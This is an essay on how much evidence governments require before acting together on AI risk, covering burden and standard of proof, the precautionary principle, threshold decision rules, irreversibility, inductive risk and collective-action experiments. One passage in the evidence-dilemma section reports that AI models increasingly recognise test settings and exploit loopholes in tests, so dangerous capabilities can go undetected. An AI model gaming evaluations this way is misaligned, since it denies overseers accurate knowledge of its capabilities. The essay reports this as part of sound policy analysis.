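# How much evidence states require before acting together on AI risk

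## What is an evidentiary threshold, and why does it matter when states act together?

An evidentiary threshold is the amount of evidence a government requires before it will take a given measure against a risk. Governments rarely write their thresholds down, which causes little trouble until several of them try to act together. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel to help defuse serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, officials in Washington might see a fault to fix quietly, while officials in Beijing might think they should have been told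 within the hour.

### The basic terms

An evidentiary threshold applies to a particular measure, so one government can hold several for the same risk. Criminal law works this way. In the United States, a police officer may stop and question someone on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause to make an arrest, and the prosecutor must later persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. For the same suspected crime, the standard rises with the harm that a mistake would do to the suspect. States acting together can similarly distinguish a notification trigger, the evidence at which a state must tell others, from an action trigger, the evidence at which states must do something. A channel for reporting incidents needs only a notification trigger. Governments would probably set it low, since a needless phone call does little harm, though a call that exposes a weakness in the caller's own systems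 does more.

An evidentiary threshold has two parts. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, those who say a thing is dangerous or those who say it is safe. The standard of proof determines how strong that evidence must be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. If the victim then sues for damages over the same act, the burden is still on the accuser, but the standard drops to something like "more likely than not", so a defendant can be acquitted in the criminal trial and still have to pay damages.

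Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to sell the drug. When an American company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, could keep asking for better evidence that it was safe without having to show that it was harmful. The company never produced that evidence. In West Germany, where pharmacies already sold the drug without prescription, and in other countries, mothers who had taken it gave birth to thousands of children with malformed limbs. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing, as it was here. Unlike a new kind of chair, a new drug can't go on sale until someone has studied it.

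A false alarm is action against a risk that proves unreal, and a missed alarm is a failure to act against one that proves real. Changing the threshold for action reduces one error but increases the other. For example, if the owner of a smoke detector above a toaster makes it more sensitive, it will catch more fires but also go off more often for burnt toast. If the owner makes it less sensitive, it will ignore the toast but sometimes miss a fire. Reducing both errors requires a better detector, which for governments means better evidence. People often confuse the threshold with the evidence, and ask for more research when their real complaint is about where the threshold is set.

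Joint action is a measure that several states take together or on agreed terms, from a shared warning to a common restriction. A state is pivotal if the measure would fail without it. Suppose the residents of a block of flats agree to shut off the gas if anyone suspects a leak, and the main valve is in one resident's kitchen. Most of them would shut it off at the first odd smell, but if the resident with the valve wants a reading from a gas meter first, everyone has to wait for the reading.

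Whether a state's participation is essential depends on the action proposed. A common limit on training the most capable AI models would have little effect without the United States or China, because the leading developers are based there. Other states could issue a joint public warning without either country, though it would carry less authority.

### Two forms of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle in environmental law is the best-known general answer to the question of how much evidence is enough. It is a family of rules, varying considerably in strength, under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm.

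The weak form appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures. This excludes full certainty as too high a standard of proof but leaves governments free to choose any lower one. A government can accept Principle 15 and still decline to act because it judges that the threatened damage is neither serious nor irreversible, or that no available measure is cost-effective. The burden of proof also stays roughly where it was, since somebody still has to point to the threat.

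The strong form of the precautionary principle requires whoever wants to make or release a thing to prove it safe first. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners took this position in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public. The argument for it is that makers know their products best, profit from them, and can usually pay for the tests. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued against it in *Laws of Fear* (2005) on the grounds that refusing a technology also carries risks, so a rule that forbids everything nobody has proved safe would, taken literally, forbid the refusal too.

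That is a serious objection to a strong form that also demands certainty, but it has less force against a strong form with a moderate standard. Drug regulators have used a moderate standard for decades, approving medicines with known side effects when trials show enough benefit.

The burden of proof and the standard of proof can vary independently, so a rule that sounds strict can turn out to be lax. The table applies four combinations of the two to an imaginary rule on releasing AI models.

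| | Modest evidence is enough | Strong evidence is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Those who allege danger carry the burden** | Regulators may block a release after one credible test shows a danger | Regulators may block a release only after several independent teams confirm the danger |
| **The maker carries the burden** | The maker may release after running a short list of its own tests | The maker may release only after outside experts have tried and failed to find a danger |

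The top-left rule would probably stop more releases than the bottom-left rule, even though it leaves the burden of proof on the regulator. The bottom-left rule has the strong precautionary form, but a company could satisfy it in an afternoon.

Some AI companies have already accepted the burden of proof for one risk and one fairly cheap measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes what happened. In 2025 several companies ran capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, usually before release. The tests could not rule out a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm, in this case the ability to help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional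 safeguards because they could not show that the models weren't dangerous, even though nobody had shown that they were. These safeguards still let the companies sell the product, and it is much less clear that any of them would have cancelled a release on the same evidence.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote their review to help policymakers with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems are becoming more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench interventions that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

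The second half of the dilemma is a missed alarm. The first half includes false alarms, but also cases where a government is right about a risk and chooses the wrong remedy. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A rule based only on the computing power spent on initial training would miss much of that progress, even if the danger it was meant to address were real. Such a rule is hard to remove once companies and agencies have built their routines around it.

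The July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a starker version of the dilemma in its summary, in which policymakers need evidence to govern well but the evidence may become clear only after it is too late to use. This version leaves out the downside of acting too early. A reader who saw only this version would conclude that governments should always act sooner, which does not follow from the dilemma as Bengio and colleagues state it.

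Regulators of chemicals and medicines face a version of this problem too. Fast change makes it worse for AI, mainly because evidence of safety goes out of date faster than evidence of danger. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Models have since far exceeded that. Suppose a careful study of a dangerous capability takes a year from design to publication. If it finds that last year's model had the capability, this year's stronger models very likely have it too, at least before their developers add safeguards. But a government can infer little about the models now on sale from a finding that last year's model lacked it.

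Testing is similarly lopsided. Dangerous behaviour in a test shows that a model is capable of it, but safe behaviour may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish test settings from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Under the strong precautionary form, AI makers would therefore have to keep proving safety again because no proof would last, while under the ordinary burden, regulators would be trying to show danger with tests that increasingly miss it.

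Some decisions are also hard to take back. A regulator can order a medicine off the shelves, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once the developer has published them and people have made copies.

Early action still needs justification, because rules go out of date and, where evidence arrives quickly, a short wait may teach a government a lot. The dilemma is hardest for measures that are burdensome and difficult to reverse, such as a ban on a class of models, and much easier for a duty to keep records or report incidents. A government can reasonably ask for a great deal of evidence before imposing the first kind of measure and little before imposing the second.

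### Three questions that often get confused

When a government declines to join a common measure and says there isn't enough evidence yet, it may doubt that the risk is real, that the measure's benefits justify its burdens, or that other states will act too. Evidence about the danger directly addresses only the first doubt. One way to tell which doubt is holding the government back is to ask whether a better study, a less burdensome measure, or a binding promise from a rival would change its mind.

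Scientific reviews are designed to answer the first question. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and could hardly have done so with a panel of government nominees reading the drafts. Their list of nominating countries and organisations includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers and advisers work at American universities. So the United States, the country that matters most to many of the proposed measures, had no official nominee in the best-known joint attempt to answer even the first question.

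The second question covers more than money. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed talks with China on AI but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A new study of biological weapons would not answer this objection to giving up national control, whether or not Kratsios thinks the risks are grave.

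The third question affects the second, because a restriction that rivals ignore burdens a state nearly as much as one they follow and protects it less. A government could therefore be fully convinced of a danger and still stay out. It might call the science unsettled because that sounds better than admitting it does not trust its rivals. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell this distrust from real scientific doubt, and a great deal of research aimed at persuading such a government would be wasted.

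### Why trade, health and climate are useful comparisons

Governments have argued over these questions for decades in other fields, and in three of them they left a record detailed enough to check.

In trade law, countries have challenged one another's food bans, such as the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, before adjudicators who had to decide in writing who must prove what. AI differs because the model that started a dispute would be replaced many times during a ten-year case, while a growth hormone would remain the same molecule.

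The World Health Organization can declare an international emergency while the evidence is still incomplete, so its record is relevant to whether a shared institution can act early. But hardly any government wants an outbreak, whereas many want AI models that find flaws in software, even though attackers can use the same skill. A warning about such a model is also a warning about something its owner values.

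Climate change is the case where governments came closest to agreeing on a risk, through decades of joint scientific assessment, so it can show how far such agreement helps them agree on a response. But climate scientists work largely from open measurements that any country can check. Much of the evidence about dangerous AI capabilities is held by the companies that built the models, and neither those companies nor their governments are eager to share it with a rival.

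## Why can two governments read the same evidence and reach different decisions?

Two governments can agree on every fact about a risk and still disagree about whether to act. Evidence helps them estimate how likely the harm is, but how likely it must be to justify a measure depends on what the measure costs, how well it works and how bad the harm would be.

### A simple rule for when to act

Suppose a harm would cost a state an amount L, and the chance of it is p if the state does nothing. For a cost C, the state can take a measure that cuts that chance by a fraction e. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Taking the measure costs C plus the risk that remains, (1 − e)pL. The measure is the cheaper choice when C is less than epL, so the state should act when

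p > C / (eL)

Weather forecasters have long used a version of this rule. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives it for users of European weather forecasts, assuming that protection always works (e = 1), so the threshold is C/L. Earlier studies collected in the paper put this ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower should therefore cover the fruit at a 5% chance of rain, while a road crew should not grit the roads at a 5% chance of ice.

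Two imaginary states, A and B, would each lose 1,000 (in any unit) from the same harm, and each can take a measure that halves the risk. A would give up 10 to take it, and B would give up 100. A should act if the probability of the harm is above 10/500, or 2%, and B if it is above 100/500, or 20%.

Suppose both governments start out thinking the risk is 1% likely to be real. The strength of new evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the risk is real than if it is not. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

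| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold probability | 2% | 20% |
| Threshold as odds | 1 to 49 | 1 to 4 |
| Starting odds (1%) | 1 to 99 | 1 to 99 |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 99/49, about 2 | 99/4, about 25 |

If a test of a new AI model gives a result ten times more probable when the danger is real than when it is not, both states raise their estimate of the danger to odds of 10 to 99, or about 9%. A should then act and B should not, even though both have read the evidence correctly. A second independent result of the same strength would raise both estimates to about 50%, and they would then agree to act.

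The odds also show how each state weighs its two possible errors. A false alarm loses A 10, while a missed alarm loses it 490 (the 500 of harm it could have averted, less the 10 it saved). A therefore treats a missed alarm as 49 times as bad as a false one, which is the 1 to 49 ratio in the table. B's losses are 100 and 400, so it treats a missed alarm as four times as bad.

### Changing one thing at a time

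Governments can also differ in their starting beliefs. If A had started at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 20, nearly as much as B, although its stakes are the same as before. To an outside observer, a sceptical A looks much like an A with a lot to lose from acting. Asking each government for its current probability would distinguish the two cases, because governments that differ only in their stakes should give the same number.

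**Exposure to harm.** A country whose hospitals run on old software has more to lose from AI-assisted hacking than one that has replaced its systems. If A stood to lose 200 instead of 1,000, its threshold would rise from 2% to 10%. But a country ten times larger has the same threshold if its loss and its cost are both ten times larger.

A state with leading AI firms gives up sales, tax revenue and perhaps a military advantage when it restricts them, so it resembles B. A state without such firms resembles A, but it can usually do less about the risk on its own. If A's measure cut the risk by 5% instead of 50%, its threshold would also be 20%. A government with little to lose from a restriction can therefore have good reason not to act alone and a strong interest in getting a state like B to join.

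Some governments must justify their measures in court. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit on benzene in workplaces because the agency had not first shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. If government A's law required it to show that a danger was more likely than not, A would need a likelihood ratio of 99, even though its own costs and losses would justify acting at a probability of 2%. Courts can also hold governments responsible for failing to act. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, which experts had warned about nearly two years earlier.

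Two governments can reach different decisions because they trust the source of the evidence to different degrees. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model has a dangerous capability. An honest laboratory would report this 50% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it were not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25, just enough for B to act. But if B thinks there is a one in ten chance that the laboratory would report danger whatever it found, perhaps because a rival government wants B's firms to slow down, the report has a 55% chance of appearing if the danger is real and about a 12% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio then falls below 5, which is too low for B to act.

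A better test would not solve this. As long as B holds that suspicion, it must expect the report at least 10% of the time when there is no danger, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10. That is too low for any single report from that laboratory to raise B's estimate of the danger from 1% to 20%. A needs a ratio of only about 2, so it would act on the same report.

### Waiting when a choice cannot be undone

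The rule so far treats the decision as now or never, but a government can often wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while studying a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. A planner who replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. This is because the planner can still build the road later if new evidence favours it, but can't restore the forest after felling it.

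Fisher pointed out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. A government gains nothing by waiting if it has no prospect of better evidence.

Suppose A and B both now put the chance that the danger is real at 25%, above both thresholds. The measure can't be undone, and a study will settle the question in a year. If B acts now, it gains 25 on average (0.25 × 500 − 100). If it waits and acts only if the danger proves real, it gains 100 on average (0.25 × 400), provided the harm doesn't arrive first. Waiting is a mistake for B only if a real danger has more than a 75% chance of striking within the year. A gains 115 by acting now and at most 122.5 by waiting, so waiting is a mistake for A once that chance passes about 6%. If the chance is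 between about 6% and 75%, A does better to act now and B does better to wait for the study.

According to *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006), irreversible harm is a reason to act early, but the money sunk into a policy is a reason to wait. Among the climate models Pindyck reviewed, those without catastrophes gave some support for going slowly. Those with catastrophes could favour earlier and stricter limits, but only if the chance of catastrophe rose strongly with the concentration of greenhouse gases. The modellers mostly assumed the catastrophes rather than inferring them from data.

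AI involves both kinds of irreversibility, because rules can become entrenched and published model weights cannot be recalled. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) also treats research as irreversible, on the grounds that people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how.

What a government learns by waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed news about the future arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. But much of what people know about AI comes from building and using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, and propose a cap on how fast a technology may scale up, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that this cap gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what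 a firm has learnt privately or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. However, their model has only one regulator, and A and B would set different caps.

Governments can also disagree about when to pause. In the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), developers should pause early if safety research is as productive now as it will be later and its lessons carry over to stronger AI systems. Pausing later can be better if stronger systems speed up the research and early lessons would no longer apply to them, but it leaves less protection until then.

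A government can sometimes split a measure into a part it can undo and a part it can't. In 1976, after a swine flu outbreak at an American army base, the US government made a vaccine and gave it to more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a paralysing nerve disorder. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for making one decision to produce and use the vaccine, instead of two. The government could have stored the doses and waited for a second outbreak.

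### Is "enough evidence" a scientific question?

If the right threshold depends on the stakes, nobody can call the evidence sufficient without some view of the stakes. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this applies to scientists in their own work. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that judgment depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk means the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

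*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine that a physician wants for children and a vet wants for pet monkeys. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single verdict of safe or unsafe could be wrong for one of them. Applying the stricter standard to both could lead the vet to reject a batch that is good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should give both the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

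Weather forecasting offers some evidence for Jeffrey's advice. Richardson compared a single yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead with probability forecasts. Users gained nothing from the yes-or-no forecast if their cost of taking precautions was below about 20% or above about 60% of their potential loss. Every user did better with the probabilities, as long as each acted at their own threshold.

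Rudner had already objected to the proposal, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that p is the right number. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that sort either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. The objection seems less damaging in practice than in logic, because a scientist can report a range, and an error of a few points matters only to someone whose threshold for acting is close to the reported probability.

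*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raised a harder problem, that values can enter before anyone has a probability to report. Its main example is dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant. For a 1978 study, Dow Chemical toxicologists dosed rats for two years, and pathologists then looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Pathologists evaluated the same slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and got different counts. For the last evaluation, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists resorted to majority votes. Counting doubtful cases as harmless makes dioxin look safer and risks weak regulation, while counting them as cancers risks needless expense. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have fully solved this, because heavily dosed rats had visibly damaged livers.

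Researchers had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, but the study had only 50 animals per group, too few to detect a 1% increase. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. A regulator who received only a final probability would not have known that researchers had made this choice.

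MacGillivray (2019) defended the older ideal of keeping value judgments out of risk assessment, arguing that they belong in a structured analysis of the decision. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) replied in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that research involves trade-offs no formal method can settle. Douglas's dioxin case supports them but also suggests a partial remedy. Analysts can publish the result under each reading of the doubtful slides and each assumption about a safe dose. This works for two or three disputed choices, but twenty would produce too many results to read.

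Jeffrey's argument is stronger for an expert panel that advises many governments than it was for the physician and the vet. When the evidence points to 9%, a panel that announces "insufficient evidence of danger" has imposed B's threshold on A. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues makes no policy recommendations, but this doesn't fully avoid the problem, because a phrase like "strong evidence" already implies a standard. A single probability is also not enough if governments start from different beliefs. The panel would do better to publish an estimated likelihood ratio, which each government can combine with its own prior beliefs, and to say how the estimate changes with disputed readings of the evidence, such as whether to count a hacking task that a model almost completed.

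### Where the rule breaks down

Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability of a danger. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days to which they gave a 10% chance of rain, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. For cases without probabilities, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a criterion called minimax, which selects the option whose worst case is least bad. If the danger is real, doing nothing loses 1,000, while acting loses on average 510 for A and 600 for B, so under minimax both should act. But by the same reasoning they should act whatever the evidence, and against any other imaginable danger with the same stakes. Jeffrey thought minimax too pessimistic as a general rule. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but admitted that he could not explain when.

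Governments can often decide from a rough range for the probability. If experts agree that it lies between 3% and 15%, government A should act and government B should not, and research that only narrowed the range would change neither decision.

Catastrophic losses with no agreed size are a worse problem. If L were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, B's threshold would fall from 20% to 0.02%. Some people would put no finite figure on human extinction, and then any probability above zero justifies any measure with a finite cost. Opponents of the measure can likewise claim that falling behind a rival would be catastrophic, which makes C enormous too. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, accept that a governor who uses the rule to decide on evacuating a city must put a number on human suffering. People can argue about that number for a hurricane, but they at least have past hurricanes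 to refer to. The rule also assumes that a government cares only about average losses. A government that would accept higher average losses to avoid ruin should act at a lower probability than C/(eL).

Finally, ministries within the same government can hold different thresholds. A health ministry will be blamed for missing a real threat and a trade ministry for acting on a false alarm, so the government's decision may depend on which of them is in charge. Officials also have personal stakes. In 1976 David Sencer, the head of the US disease control agency, argued for vaccination on the grounds that the government could bear needless spending better than needless deaths. That reasoning supports a low threshold and was defensible given what officials knew at the time, but Sencer lost his job the following year.

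## What happens to joint action when thresholds differ?

In the last section's example, each state could protect itself. State A should act against a danger that is more than 2% likely, and state B should wait until it is more than 20% likely. Suppose now that the measure works only if both states take it, so a state that acts alone wastes its money. As before, each state stands to lose 1,000, and the measure halves the risk and costs A 10 and B 100.

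### Paying or pressing the reluctant state

At a probability of 15%, the joint measure would save each state 75 on average. A would spend 10 and gain 65. B would spend 100 and lose 25, so B refuses, which leaves A without protection too. Together the two states would have gained 40. If A pays B between 25 and 65 to join, both are better off than without the measure.

Together the states would save 1,000p, where p is the probability of the danger, and spend 110. The measure therefore benefits them jointly once p passes 11%, the threshold that a single government ruling both countries would use. Between 11% and 20%, A could pay B enough to take part and still gain. Below 11%, A's gain is too small to cover B's loss. At 5%, for example, A would gain only 15 and B would lose 75.

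Where every pivotal state must agree, the most demanding one sets the threshold unless somebody compensates or pressures it. Political scientists call a similar claim the law of the least ambitious program, a name from Arild Underdal. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, describe it as the claim that the least enthusiastic party limits what states do together. They point out that it concerns unanimous decisions, whereas some international bodies vote by majority. Majority voting helps less when the outvoted state is pivotal and can ignore the result.

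Pressure can also work in place of payment. If A threatens B with a tariff that would cost B more than 25, B should join at 15%. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, used both methods. Its members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and in 1990 they agreed on a fund to help poorer members pay for substitutes.

Payment has a safeguard that pressure lacks, because A will not pay more than the measure is worth to it. At a probability of 6%, A would gain 20 from the measure and B would lose 70. A would not pay enough to cover B's loss, but a large enough threat could force B to join, leaving the two states 50 worse off in total. Payment is also difficult between military rivals, because whatever A hands over may strengthen B in ways A will regret.

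### When a state can act alone, or gain by holding back

If A could halve the risk to both states by itself, it would act at 2% and B would get the protection free, so the least demanding state would set the threshold. Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose each state can cut the shared risk by a quarter on its own. A should then act above 4%, while B would act unprompted only above 40%. Above 20%, B's action would save the two states more than it costs, so between 20% and 40% A has reason to pay B to act. At 15%, B is right to stay out, even if this looks like free riding, because acting would cost 100 and save the two states only 75.

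Restrictions can also move an activity instead of stopping it. Suppose a restriction by both states would still halve the risk, but one by A alone would cut it by only a tenth, because most of the restricted work would move to B and earn B 30. A should now act alone only above 10%. Once A has acted, B will join only above 32.5%, since joining means giving up the new business as well as paying the old cost.

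A's willingness to act alone can therefore hurt it. At 25%, A gains 15 by restricting alone, and B then stays out. If A could convince B that it would restrict only if B did, B would gain 25 by joining, and A would gain 115. But B may doubt that A would refrain, because A does better by acting alone than by doing nothing.

A different problem arises when a state can gain on a rival by letting it restrict first. Suppose the measure again needs both states, and whichever holds back while the other restricts gains 60 at the other's expense, in sales or military position. At 25%, B gains 25 by following A and 60 by not following, so A should not go first. B, the more reluctant state, should go first instead, because A has more to lose if the measure fails and would gain 115 by following, compared with 60 by holding back. B would need to be about 86% sure that A would follow, because it would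 lose 160 if A did not. Alternatively, A could go first and promise B more than 35 once B had followed.

### What groups do in the laboratory

Economists and psychologists have tested some of this reasoning with games played for real money. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published one such game, about avoiding a shared loss, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The players were students in 30 groups of six. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group's account reached €120, its members kept the money they had left. Otherwise they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

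Each player's fair share was €20, and paying it would protect their remaining €20. A player who contributed nothing risked losing €40, so by the threshold rule a fair share was worth paying only if the risk was above 50%. None of the ten groups facing a 10% risk reached the target, which was reasonable under that rule, and one of the ten facing 50% did. But only half of the groups facing 90% succeeded, even though every player had the same stakes and knew the odds. The players could not talk to one another, and agreeing about the danger was not enough for them to trust each other to pay.

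Governments rarely know exactly how much action will avert a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip anyone bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, both nonbinding, and then chose how many chips to buy. The groups differed only in how precisely they knew the number of chips required, which was 150 on average.

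| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups (of 10) that made sure of avoiding it | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the 140 to 160 condition, every group suffered it.

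This sharp break follows from the value of an additional expensive chip to its buyer, who pays €1 and gets back €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. When the danger point is exactly 150 and the other players contribute their share, a single missing chip costs everyone €15, so each player has a strong reason to buy. If the danger point could be anywhere between 145 and 155, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. With a range of 140 to 160, it lowers the chance by only a twentieth, worth €0.75, so the player is better off keeping the euro, even though the chip would reduce the ten players' combined expected loss by €7.50. In theory, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by €0.95.

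Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduces cooperation much less than uncertainty about the danger point. In an experiment published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg left the size of the loss uncertain, and groups that knew the danger point still cooperated. A loss that is equally likely to be €10 or €20 averages €15, and the last chip needed to avoid it is decisive either way. When the danger point is uncertain, each player knows that their own contribution will probably change nothing.

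The formula also implies that a larger loss makes cooperation possible over a wider range of uncertainty. With a loss of €150, players should cooperate over a range of about 158 chips. So evidence that a catastrophe would be much worse than governments had assumed could help them cooperate, even if the location of the danger point remained just as uncertain.

Better science might narrow the range in time. To test this, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave 240 people a version of the six-player game in which the target was either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups with an unknown target received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Groups that knew the target avoided the loss 90% of the time, while groups with an unknown target and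 no warning had an average chance of 42%. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 left the chance at 38%. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised contributions significantly and the chance of avoiding the loss to 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, the higher chance could have been luck.

Even in the best-warned groups, only two in ten collected the $132 that would have made them completely safe, though this took just $22 from each player. Barrett has told Climate Central, a climate news organisation, that scientists can never reduce uncertainty about climate thresholds to near zero. The same reasoning applies to an agreement that holds AI developers below some level of capability. If experts can place the danger only within a wide range, each government can tell itself that its own small breach will probably make no difference. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude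 that states then need to create their own penalty, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. States can set an exact line at which the penalty applies, even when the danger point is unknown.

### How far students can stand in for states

In the condition where nobody narrowed the target, Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested players would contribute $11.42 per group, but the student groups averaged $101.40. A finance minister spending taxpayers' money might be less generous. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, came a little closer to real negotiations by dividing groups of 18 people into six "countries" of three. Players tended to elect selfish representatives, and the fairer countries largely made up the shortfall.

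Students in most of these games also had identical stakes, unlike A and B. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an exception, an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three players in each group contribute the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three contribute nothing. The players who had kept their money continued to give less afterwards. When players could announce their planned contributions, many more groups succeeded, because the richer players signalled that they would make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them.

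Unlike students in a laboratory, states can pay one another, impose tariffs and renegotiate over decades. This could make cooperation easier or give states more ways to avoid contributing. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. I would not expect an AI agreement to collapse at the same width of uncertainty at which cooperation collapsed among students in Magdeburg, but states, like students, have more reason to contribute when their contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold.

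*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), another experiment with this kind of game,

 found that letting players share their mood and expectations helped groups succeed but did not move the committed free riders. The experimenters suggest that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. That is good advice when the sceptics are optional, but it fails when one of them is pivotal.

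### Why governments misreport what they know

So far A and B have agreed on the probability. In practice one government often knows more than the other, and each has a reason to distort what it reports. B gains from delay, so it has a reason to ask for more proof. At a probability of 15%, B loses 25 by joining. If B convinces A that it puts the probability at only 8%, it will appear to lose 60, and A may offer it a larger payment.

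A has the opposite temptation. Suppose only A's scientists have studied the danger, B cannot check their work, and B starts out thinking that every probability from 0 to 30% is equally likely. A wants B to join whenever the probability is above 2%. If B believed whatever it heard, A would report 25% every time the true figure was above 2%. B can work this out, so when A reports 25%, B can infer only that the true figure is between 2% and 30%, which averages 16%. That is too low for B to join, so B stays out even when the true figure is 28%, at which A would gain 130 from the joint measure and B would gain 40.

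Economists call messages like A's cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the listener cannot verify them. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a better-informed sender whose interests differ from the listener's will in effect report only a broad range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better as their preferences become more similar.

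This gives A another reason to pay. If A pays B 45 for joining, the measure costs each of them 55, and both have a threshold of 11%. A then has no reason to report 25% when the truth is 8%, because A would also lose by acting at 8%. B can therefore believe A's report. This works only if both know the measure's true cost to B, which B has a reason to exaggerate.

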